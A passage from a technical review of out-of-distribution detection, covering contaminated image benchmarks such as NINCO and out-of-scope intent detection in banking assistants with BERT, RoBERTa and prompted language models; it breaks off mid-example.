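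The maximum logit of a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy birds and 79.3% on the hard ones, and 78.7% and 72.8% on the corresponding ImageNet sets. The bird, car and aircraft experiments did not use networks pretrained on ImageNet because ImageNet has overlapping classes. *SphOR* (2025) reports results on the benchmark both with and without ImageNet pretraining.

MOS, the method whose performance dropped least in the full-spectrum tests, uses a two-level hierarchy in which known classes are sorted into groups and each group has an "others" label. The choice of groups therefore affects which images the detector accepts as dogs. Suppose one group contains dog breeds and the only other group contains vehicles. The network isn't trained to label a cat "others", so it would probably accept a cat as some kind of dog. If there is also a group of cat breeds, the network learns to exclude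 cats from the dog group.

### How often were the "novel" images familiar?

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked the test sets for ImageNet-1K by eye. They looked at 400 random images from each set, ignored the unclear ones, and counted how many showed an object from a known class:

| Test set | Images showing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
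| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of these errors come from the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", and "hay" is a known class. The Semantic Shift Benchmark treats "rainbow lorikeet" as new although "lorikeet" is known. Checking WordNet doesn't reveal all such cases, because "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet the images in that class mostly show German shepherds. Other errors come from individual images. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras. Some of the ResNet-50's confident predictions on striped textures, which looked like mistakes earlier, may therefore have been correct.

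To measure the effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects and tested a vision transformer again. The measure is the share of supposedly novel images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones:

| Score | Places, all images (%) | Places, cleaned (%) | Species, all images (%) | Species, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
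| Mahalanobis distance | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

On Places the two detectors looked about equal before the cleaning, but the Mahalanobis distance was almost eight points better after it. Uncleaned scores can make a detector look better than a perfect one. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects would accept about 54% of Species, and so would score worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which accepted 49.5%. A network that recognises a small orange in the background also does worse on an uncleaned test than one that misses it.

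The contamination also widens the measured gap between near and far inputs. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet, keeps 980 of the benchmark's 1,000 hard classes, so it probably contains a similar share of known objects. Two of the three far sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, contain few. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the images in NINCO, the other near set, one by one. With a ResNet-50, Long and colleagues report MSP scores of 72.1% on SSB-hard and 80.2% on NINCO. Using only NINCO as the near set narrows the gap from 9 points to 5 for MSP and from about 18 to 12.5 for ASH.

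NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Its images come from 64 classes, 35 of them from the Species dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues required that no image fit any keyword for a known class. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the keywords for one known class include "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. They included the northern elephant seal, which, unlike the known class "sea lion", has no external ears. They inspected every image themselves and removed those in which a known object was even partly visible.

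New classes can be hard to detect even when the labels are clean. The best detector in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted as known 98% of images of the Galápagos fur seal, which networks often confuse with the sea lion. It also accepted 84% of donuts, often confused with bagels, and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese, often confused with carbonara. The fur seal photographs do contain enough information to recognise the animal, since a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them correctly.

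NINCO's rule also involves a choice about what counts as new. One of the older test images shows a flying fox, which is not a known class, with oranges in the background. The image counts as familiar under the rule because "orange" is a known class, but someone monitoring wildlife would probably want the detector to flag it.

### Can some new classes be impossible to detect?

Long and colleagues argue that some supposedly novel inputs are undetectable in principle, because of how the training labels divide the known data. They first consider linear classifiers and assume that the inputs of class $i$ follow a normal distribution around a centre $\mu_i$, with the same spread in all directions. The semantic difference space consists of every direction that one can build from the differences between the centres:

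$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}.$$

They prove that, under mild assumptions, the trained classifier responds only to the part of an input that lies in $S$. If the centres of a new class and a known class differ only outside $S$, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both classes, however far apart the centres are. The earlier two-number example is such a case, because the new class differs from the second known class only in the number that doesn't separate the known classes.

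The cat is a less extreme case. Suppose one feature measures how much an object looks like an animal and another measures the length of its muzzle. Vehicles are centred on $(0, 0)$, dogs on $(4, 1)$ and cats on $(4, -1)$, each with a standard deviation of 1. Cats and dogs are 2 units apart, but only 0.49 units of that lie in the direction that separates dogs from vehicles. MSP then detects cats with an AUROC of about 63%, while muzzle length alone would separate cats from dogs with an AUROC of 92%. Detection fails completely only when the difference within $S$ is exactly zero, so real classes are more likely to be hard to detect than impossible.

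With $k$ known classes, $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions, so finer labels should leave fewer blind spots. Long and colleagues tested this with 126 dog classes from ImageNet. They chose 100 of them and trained one ResNet-50 to tell the 100 apart. Another learned a single "dog" class that combined the 100, along with 99 classes of other things. The detectors then faced the remaining 26 dog classes, with the 100 training breeds as the familiar images. A second test used 20 kinds of objects other than dogs:

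| Score | New breeds, one "dog" class (%) | New breeds, 100 dog classes (%) | Other objects, one "dog" class (%) | Other objects, 100 dog classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.4 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 95.2 |
| Energy | 52.2 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 97.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.3 | 75.4 | 74.7 | 98.0 |

Long and colleagues tried 15 detectors on a model with one "dog" class, and all scored between 50% and 53% on new breeds. They conclude that an unseen breed is a fair test for a model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has only "dog". The breed classifier was also better at detecting objects other than dogs, although it had learned nothing about them. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of breed information in those images. The comparison is uneven, though, because the breed classifier's familiar images were all dogs, while the other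 model's included 99 further classes.

Other models might still detect such inputs. The networks in these experiments had learned only from the labels in each experiment, and a network pretrained on a broader collection might still distinguish breeds after learning a single "dog" class. Even when a detector performs at chance level, the features may contain the information it needs, since detectors often fail to use information that is there.

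To measure how much the features retain, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe, much like the oracle in the earlier experiments, on half of each novel test set and an equal number of known images. They compared its AUROC with the best of ten detectors, with ImageNet-1K as the known data:

| Test set | Best detector (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | 85.2 | 93.6 |
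| iNaturalist | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.5 | 96.4 |

They suggest that a low probe score indicates a poor choice of novel data. The only low score here is for ImageNet-V2, which contains known classes, so a class-based detector should accept its images. By this measure, every new-class set they examined looks detectable.

They also take the large difference on SSB-hard as a sign that it is worth looking for better detectors. But if 41.6% of those images show known classes and look as familiar as ordinary known images, a detector that separates the rest perfectly from known images would score only about 79%, and the best detector already reaches 77.2%. The probe can score higher because it trains on images from the same supposedly novel classes, so it could learn to flag rainbow lorikeets even though lorikeet is a known class.

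### What each rule leaves undecided

A fixed class hierarchy makes it repeatable to decide whether a class is new, but someone still has to choose the hierarchy and the level at which to separate classes. ImageNet-OOD and NINCO have the same 1,000 known classes, yet the Galápagos fur seal is a new class in NINCO and could not appear in ImageNet-OOD. A hybrid such as a liger also has no natural place in a hierarchy, and a hierarchy doesn't determine how to treat an image that contains both a known and an unknown object.

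The user's purpose can settle the flying fox case, because the right answer can differ between a wildlife monitor and a fruit sorter. This approach works less well for inputs the user never considered, which detectors are often meant to catch. Someone who asks for a dog classifier may not have decided whether wolves count as dogs. The detector also needs some representation of the purpose, such as extra training classes or a written list of class names.

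Novelty can instead depend on the model's behaviour. If an input is novel whenever the classifier gets it wrong, someone still has to decide whether "dog" is wrong for a cat, which depends on what the label means. The semantic difference space avoids that question by defining novelty by what the classifier has become sensitive to. A husky could then be novel for a model trained on other breeds and familiar for one with a single "dog" class. This rule is useful for judging whether a test is fair to a detection method, but it can also be used to excuse any blind spot in a system that was supposed to reject huskies.

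Because no single list of novel classes suits every use, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing a detector's result for each class as well as the average. A reader who thinks donuts and bagels are the same kind of thing can then leave out the donuts. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets, so readers can at least compare two ways of separating known classes from new ones.

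## How do text classifiers handle requests just outside their scope?

In text classification, the known classes are often the things a product can do. A banking assistant might be able to show a balance, block a lost card and handle 50 or so other kinds of request. Intent detection matches each message to one of these supported requests, or intents. An out-of-scope query is a message that matches none of them.

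Suppose the assistant can show a balance but can't open a joint account. It might receive these four messages:

| Message | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much money do I have? | ID | It matches a supported intent. |
| hw mch mony do i hav | Covariate-shifted ID | The intent is the same and only the spelling differs. |
| Can I open a joint account with my sister? | Near-OOD | It is a banking request that the assistant doesn't support. |
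| Will it rain tomorrow? | Far-OOD | It has nothing to do with banking. |

Some tests divide out-of-scope queries more finely than near and far. The evaluation in *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), an open-source library for building text classifiers, uses four levels. "Close" queries belong to held-out intents from the same broad category as the known intents, and "mid" queries belong to held-out intents from other categories in the same dataset. "Far" queries come from a dataset on a different subject, and "very far" queries are generated gibberish.

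### The CLINC150 dataset

Until 2019, the public datasets for intent detection had almost no out-of-scope queries. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to fill this gap. It has 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, credit cards, travel and cooking. Crowd workers wrote 150 queries for each intent, with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

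The dataset also has 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Workers wrote some of these for one of the 150 intents, but the queries matched none of them. Workers wrote the others from prompts on topics that Larson and colleagues found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries written from these prompts were out of scope, so people often fail to write out-of-scope queries even when they try.

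Larson and colleagues compared several ways of rejecting such queries. One adds a 151st class and trains it on 100 or 250 out-of-scope examples. Another uses only known intents for training and rejects a query if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Method | Accuracy on the 150 intents (%) | Out-of-scope queries caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
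| Support vector machine on word counts | Extra class, 100 examples | 91.0 | 14.5 |
| BERT | Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| BERT | Confidence threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| BERT | Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Rasa, a chatbot platform | Extra class, 250 examples | 90.9 | 66.0 |

BERT was the most accurate classifier, but it answered at least four in ten out-of-scope queries as if they were supported. Larson and colleagues focus on this error because it gives the user a completely wrong response. Rejecting a supported query does less harm, because the assistant can ask the user to rephrase.

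The choice of threshold probably explains most of the gap between the 52.3% and the AUROC of about 97% that Ren and colleagues measured for MSP with a fine-tuned BERT on the same dataset. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The validation set has 3,000 supported queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so a threshold that rejects many supported queries scores badly even if it catches every out-of-scope one. The chosen threshold therefore favours accepting queries, even though BERT's confidence ranks the two groups well.

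### Requests from the same domain

CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are a poor test for an assistant that only does banking. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues read 100 of them and found four related to banking and none to credit cards (*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, 2021).

They therefore built two datasets with both kinds of out-of-scope query. The first uses CLINC150's banking and credit card domains separately. Each domain has 15 intents, and they held out five that resemble some of the other ten. In banking, for example, they held out questions about when a bill is due and kept questions about how much the bill is. The second, BANKING77-OOS, takes 77 fine-grained banking intents and holds out 27 of them, including "card swallowed" and "age limit". In both datasets, the original CLINC150 out-of-scope queries are the out-of-domain requests.

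The table shows results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, after training on ten examples per intent. RoBERTa was generally the best of the five models tested. Precision is the share of rejected queries that were out of scope.

| Known intents | Out-of-scope queries | Accuracy on known intents (%) | Out-of-scope queries caught (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in banking | Same domain | 76.6 | 86.4 | 72.7 |
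| 10 in banking | Other domains | 89.2 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| 10 in credit cards | Same domain | 81.0 | 83.9 | 75.8 |
| 10 in credit cards | Other domains | 87.5 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| 50 in banking (BANKING77-OOS) | Same domain | 59.7 | 79.1 | 55.8 |
| 50 in banking (BANKING77-OOS) | Other domains | 70.3 | 94.0 | 73.3 |

The BANKING77-OOS test set has 2,000 supported queries, 1,080 out-of-scope queries from banking and 1,000 from elsewhere. The classifier's detection rate is 15 percentage points lower for the out-of-scope banking queries than for the others. Based on the precision figures, it also appears to wrongly reject more supported queries in the banking test, about 34% compared with 17% in the other test.

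These results are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the confidence threshold separately for each kind of out-of-scope query, using examples of that kind. A deployed assistant has one threshold for all queries. The precision figures for the two small domains also make the gap look larger than it is, since those tests have 350 same-domain queries and 1,000 from elsewhere. In BANKING77-OOS, the two query counts are nearly equal.

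Shared words, such as "bill" in both "bill due" and "bill balance" queries, do not seem to cause most of the errors. When Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues hid the five words that each confusable pair of intents shared most often, the classifier still confused most of the pairs. It assigned one query to "bill balance" with 84% confidence when little was left except "what day" and "my water". This fits the account of near-OOD errors in images. None of the ten known intents is about a bill's due date, so the classifier did not need to learn to tell a date from an amount. Training on all the available examples instead of five per intent raised the confidence on held-out intents.

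### Changes of meaning and changes of style

Semantic and covariate shift apply to text with little change. Arora, Huang and He (2021) call covariate shift "background shift" in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They assume that a text's features divide into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. In film reviews labelled positive or negative, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, while a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

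If the two parts are independent, the background drops out of the label probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

A classifier's confidence should therefore respond to new meanings and ignore new styles. The probability of the whole text, $p(x)$, responds to both. A language model can estimate it, and the usual score is the average surprise per word or word fragment $x_t$, given the ones before it:

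$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity, from a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on the known texts, with MSP from a RoBERTa classifier. These are five of their 14 pairs, with AUROCs in percent:

| Known texts | Novel texts | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
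| Wikipedia texts on four topics | Wikipedia texts on ten other topics | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from many genres (Multi-NLI) | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| Sentence pairs from many genres (Multi-NLI) | Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | Background | 75.7 | 56.1 |

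MSP did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. This resembles the pattern in images, where logit-based scores tend to do better on near inputs and scores that use more of the input do better on far ones.

The high perplexity scores on background shift aren't necessarily an advantage. The film-review classifier was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on business reviews, so a detector that rejected the business reviews would throw away correct answers. Arora, Huang and He suggest that adapting the model may be better than detection when the shift is mostly in the background. A banking assistant that used perplexity could easily reject the misspelt question about a balance while accepting the well-spelt request for a joint account.

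Perplexity can also miss novel inputs that contain repeated phrases, because language models give such phrases high probability. In an experiment by Arora, Huang and He, the known data was Multi-NLI and the novel data was pairs with "and true is true" added five times. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, meaning it usually rated the padded pairs as more familiar than the normal ones.

The distinction also helps interpret the results for the BART model in Li and colleagues, which learned from Multi-NLI and then accepted nearly all SNLI pairs, and more than four in five QNLI pairs, as familiar. The model was right to accept most of the SNLI pairs, which have the same labels as Multi-NLI. The RoBERTa classifier that Arora, Huang and He trained on Multi-NLI was still 80.4% accurate on them, against 84.8% on its own test data. QNLI is better evidence of a failure, because its task is to decide whether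 a sentence contains the answer to a question, and Multi-NLI's labels don't fit that well. Arora, Huang and He exclude such pairs from their study on the grounds that users usually know what task a system is for.

### Giving a language model the list of intents

A large language model can classify messages without any training on them. The prompt lists the intents, and the model picks one or answers "out of scope". *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested this on CLINC150 by comparing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. The RoBERTa classifier had an extra class trained on 250 out-of-scope examples.

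| System | Accuracy on the 150 intents (%) | Out-of-scope queries caught (%) | F1 on out-of-scope queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |

F1 combines precision with the share of out-of-scope queries caught, so the table implies a precision of about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Haiku. Haiku wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported queries, and RoBERTa about ten. RoBERTa would probably have caught more out-of-scope queries with a setting strict enough to wrongly reject as many supported queries as Haiku did. Part of Haiku's advantage may therefore come from rejecting queries more readily.

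Rodrigues and Vas don't separate queries that are close to a supported domain from the rest, so their figures don't show how Haiku would handle the joint account. An older experiment in *Beyond the Known* (2024) comes closer, because it treated half of the BANKING77 intents as known, so the out-of-scope queries were also about banking. ChatGPT detected these queries best when the prompt listed five intents, and did steadily worse as the list grew. UniNL, a classifier trained on the known intents, still had an overall accuracy of 83.7% with 40 intents. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT interpreted the labels differently than their designers intended, and that a longer list creates more opportunities for such confusion.

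Broad intents can also make out-of-scope queries harder to detect. If the label "card problems" covers lost, stolen and frozen cards, a model can easily choose it for a scratched card, even if the assistant has no procedure for that. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) wrote a small dataset with 20 narrow intents and merged up to five of them at a time into broader ones. The AUROC for out-of-scope queries fell as the intents became broader and as their number grew, and it fell much more for the language models than for a small fine-tuned classifier. The models' accuracy on supported queries hardly changed with the breadth of the intents.

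One remedy is to shorten the list before asking. Arora, Jain and Merugu do this in two steps:

1. They prompt Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to choose a supported intent, without offering "out of scope" as an answer.
2. They compare the model's internal representation of the message with its representations of the training examples for that intent, and reject the message if they differ too much.

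Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use a small classifier first. If the classifier's features suggest it is uncertain, they pass the message to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents. Llama chooses one of the three or answers "out of scope".

The two methods have results on the same three datasets of real messages to company chatbots, which have between 21 and 57 intents each:

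| Chatbot | Mistral 7B with the full list: out-of-scope caught (%) | Two steps: out-of-scope caught / accuracy on known intents (%) | Three candidates: out-of-scope caught / accuracy on known intents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 46.5 | 71.5 / 76.7 | 84.0 / 75.9 |
| Fitness supplements | 37.6 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 74.4 / 83.0 |
| Online gaming | 20.5 | 95.0 / 41.1 | 74.8 / 55.7 |

Both methods catch far more out-of-scope messages than the plain prompt. But on the gaming chatbot, the two-step method gives the right answer to only 41% of supported messages. Its F1 score there is still higher than the other method's because about 68% of the test messages are out of scope. People who write to a mattress shop mostly ask about mattresses, so these datasets probably contain many near-OOD messages, although neither paper reports them separately.

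Shortlisting is weak on near queries. If the small classifier is confident about the joint account message, the language model never receives it.

### Scoring messages by likelihood

A language model can also act as a detector without seeing a list of intents. Plain perplexity is a poor choice for this because it responds to spelling and style. The likelihood ratio removes much of that by comparing two models, a general language model and a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text:

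$$\text{novelty}(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Features of the text that make it equally unlikely under both models cancel, much as uninformative features do in the relative Mahalanobis distance. These invented values for the banking assistant show the effect:

| Message | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{tuned}}$ | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much money do I have? | −20 | −8 | −12 |
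| hw mch mony do i hav | −45 | −34 | −11 |
| Can I open a joint account with my sister? | −24 | −15 | −9 |
| Will it rain tomorrow? | −18 | −19 | 1 |

The misspelt message is the most novel of the four when scored by the fine-tuned model alone. The ratio places it next to the correctly spelt one and clearly separates the question about rain from both. But the message about a joint account still scores close to the supported requests, because fine-tuning on banking messages makes most banking messages more likely.

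Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this ratio on Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, alongside a method of their own. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activations into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. For in-scope texts, they count how often each active feature in one layer occurs together with each active feature in the next. A new text is novel if its combinations are rare. The table shows AUROCs for the version of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters:

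| Known texts | Novel texts | Likelihood ratio (%) | Feature transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| Five assistant intents, mostly about music, books and films (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant bookings | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| One news category (average of four) | The three other categories | 76.5 | 92.0 |
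| 150 intents (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope queries | 86.6 | 73.9 |

The likelihood ratio is almost perfect on the far tests and much weaker on news categories and CLINC150. The feature method is clearly better than the likelihood ratio on news but clearly worse on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for CLINC150's 150 specific intents, so many different intents activate the same features. With a nine-billion-parameter model, the feature method reaches 83.6% on CLINC150, while the likelihood ratio falls slightly to 84.9%.

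All of these CLINC150 figures are well below the roughly 97% that Ren and colleagues got by applying MSP to a fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model. Neither the ratio nor the feature method uses the intent labels, from which BERT learns the boundaries between intents.

Shaheen and Mendelson list CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as near-OOD, while Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues use the same queries as their out-of-domain group. Both choices are reasonable because a request to "create a contact labeled mom" is far from banking but close to CLINC150's supported intent of sending a text message.

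Some of the mistakes novelty detectors make on news come from overlapping categories. With business news as the known category, the Shaheen and Mendelson detector gave very low novelty scores to technology stories such as "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". A person could easily file that story under business too.

### Training on out-of-scope messages

General text is an easy source of outliers, but it helps little with out-of-scope queries. Larson and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide whether a query was in scope, and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to their 250 out-of-scope examples. The BERT version caught 40.4% of out-of-scope queries. It caught 46.5% when they left out the Wikipedia sentences and balanced the classes by using fewer in-scope queries. The Wikipedia sentences did help several weaker classifiers.

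A language model can write outliers that are closer to the known texts. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, had Llama 3 70B do this for classifiers of toxic comments and harmful chatbot answers. For near outliers, they put examples of the known data in the prompt. For far outliers, the model first wrote a few examples from another domain and then imitated those. They trained a Llama 2 13B classifier with an extra class on the results. The table gives the share of novel texts that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. The last column is for a classifier trained on real examples from the novel dataset, which a developer would rarely have:

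| Known data | Novel data | MSP, no outliers (%) | Generated outliers (%) | Real outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Far: school maths problems | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online comments | Near: ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset | 92.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Answers with one kind of harm | Far: programming problems | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answers with one kind of harm | Near: a first group of other harms | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
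| Answers with one kind of harm | Near: a second group of other harms | 93.4 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

With generated outliers, the classifier solves the far tests completely and improves on every near one, but it still accepts more than half of the texts about other kinds of harm. On the first group of other harms, its accuracy on the known data also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to how similar the known and novel texts are. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of datasets, so each one handled only one kind of novelty, while an assistant has to handle all of them at once.

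These experiments don't involve intents, and near-scope requests may be harder to write. The language model would have to write banking requests that match none of the supported intents, and CLINC150's crowd workers failed to avoid supported intents about 31% of the time. The longer the list of supported intents, the more often a request meant to be unsupported will match one of them, and training on such requests would teach the assistant to turn away customers it could help.

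*DROID* (2025) creates artificial outliers without generating text. It blends the embeddings, or numerical representations, of queries from two known intents, and combines the results with real text from outside the domain. The risk of mislabelling is similar, because a point halfway between "lost card" and "stolen card" is probably still a request the assistant supports.

Zaera and colleagues found an easier way to get out-of-scope training examples. They pair a supported query, such as "I lost my card", with three intents that don't match it, and train the language model to answer "out of scope". The query is real, and the label is correct because the model chooses only among the three intents in the prompt. In their deployed booking system, which has 42 intents, this training raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8% when every message went to the language model.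 Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the rejected messages were ones the assistant supported.

The three wrong intents are chosen at random, so most of these examples are easy. For example, "I lost my card" might be paired with "exchange rate", "age limit" and "verify my identity". In use, the language model gets the three intents that the classifier ranks highest, which will often be close to the message. Drawing the wrong intents from the classifier's top choices would give the language model more near cases to learn from.

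### When scope depends on the product

People can argue about whether a wolf in an image is a kind of dog, but an assistant's scope depends less on meaning than on what its software can do. If a bank adds joint accounts, a message asking to open one moves from near-OOD to in-distribution with the same wording. Arora, Jain and Merugu note that the breadth of intents in real systems follows from the product's uses and the software interfaces it can call.

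Rodrigues and Vas tested how classifiers handle a change of scope by splitting CLINC150's intents into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. RoBERTa, trained on the first app, had an accuracy of 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because it can't output a label it wasn't trained on. Haiku, with the relevant app's intents listed in its prompt, reached 94.3% and 93.9%. Haiku can therefore switch to a new scope as soon as the list changes, but it took about a second per message, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

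A language model has usually read a great deal about requests that the assistant can't carry out. For example, it could explain how joint accounts work even if the bank's software can't open one. In image tests, the usual worry is that pretraining has already shown the model the "new" classes. Here that exposure does no harm to the test, because whether a request is in scope depends on what the assistant supports, not on how familiar the topic is. Scores based on how familiar a text looks, including the likelihood ratio, therefore measure the wrong thing for near requests unless they also use the list of supported intents.

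One message can also contain two requests, such as "What's my balance, and can I open a joint account?" A detector that gives each message one score must either reject a question the assistant could answer or accept one it couldn't. CLINC150 avoids the problem by giving each query a single label. ATIS, an older dataset of flight enquiries, has combined labels such as "flight and airfare", and Haiku often chose sensible combinations that weren't on the list, which partly explains why its accuracy was 84.1%, against 95.9% for RoBERTa. Three of the six datasets that Arora, Jain and Merugu used allow several intents per message. An assistant would do better to split such messages into separate requests and then decide whether each is in scope.

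## Should a detector flag new classes, changed conditions or likely errors?

A banking assistant that can't open joint accounts should pass such a request to a person. It should arguably do the same with a garbled question about a balance if it is about to misread it, although the balance is a supported topic. Whether a novelty detector ought to catch the garbled question depends on what the detector is for. Researchers have proposed three aims: flag only new classes, flag any departure from the training distribution, or flag whatever the model will get wrong. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the three aims give these verdicts:

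| Input | Classifier's label | New classes only | Any departure | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a dog | Dog | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Sharp photograph of a dog | Cat | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | Dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | Cat | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Wolf | Dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |

### The case for each aim

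Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag only new classes. Their examples are a wildlife site that should send an unknown species to an expert, a diagnostic tool that encounters a disease it hasn't learned, and a self-driving car that encounters a vehicle with unfamiliar dynamics. In each case, the system has no correct label to give. Tests of full-spectrum detection also count only new classes as the ones to flag.

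The argument for flagging changed conditions as well is that they often reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars by day. The categories are the same at night, but the system will probably do worse, and someone should be told. Wang and colleagues would still prefer a classifier that works well at night.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch errors, whatever their cause. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

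$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts everything in the scope and flags everything else. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore need different monitors.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose the same model-specific definition and treat the other aims as special cases of it. If a classifier labelled every image of a known class correctly under any conditions, its only errors would be on new classes. If it were perfect on ordinary images and always wrong under changed conditions, flagging its errors would mean flagging both new classes and changed conditions. Real classifiers fall in between. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labels 36.2% of the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, and a CLIP model with a similar network labels 60.6%. Accepting all the renditions would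 let through many mistakes, and rejecting them all would discard many correct answers.

The error-based definition also avoids having to decide how much change is too much. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and there is no obvious step at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. But their definition still requires judgement. They ask whether one badly overexposed picture of a dog is still a dog, which has to be decided before anyone can say whether the classifier got it right.

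### How the aim changes the ranking

In the *ImageNet-OOD* study, Yang and colleagues scored the same detectors for new-class detection and for failure detection. In the failure test, a detector should accept only the familiar images that the classifier labels correctly, and flag the misclassified ones along with all the new classes. The AUROCs are again averages over 13 networks:

| Score | New classes: ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD (%) | Failures: ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD (%) | Failures: ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD (%) |
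|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 81.0 | 71.7 |

Maximum logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding failures. Yang and colleagues traced the reversal to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The two scores rank the new classes almost identically, but maximum logit ranks the misclassified familiar images as more familiar than MSP does.

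A small invented example shows why this helps on one test and hurts on the other. Detectors A and B differ only in their novelty score for a misclassified dog:

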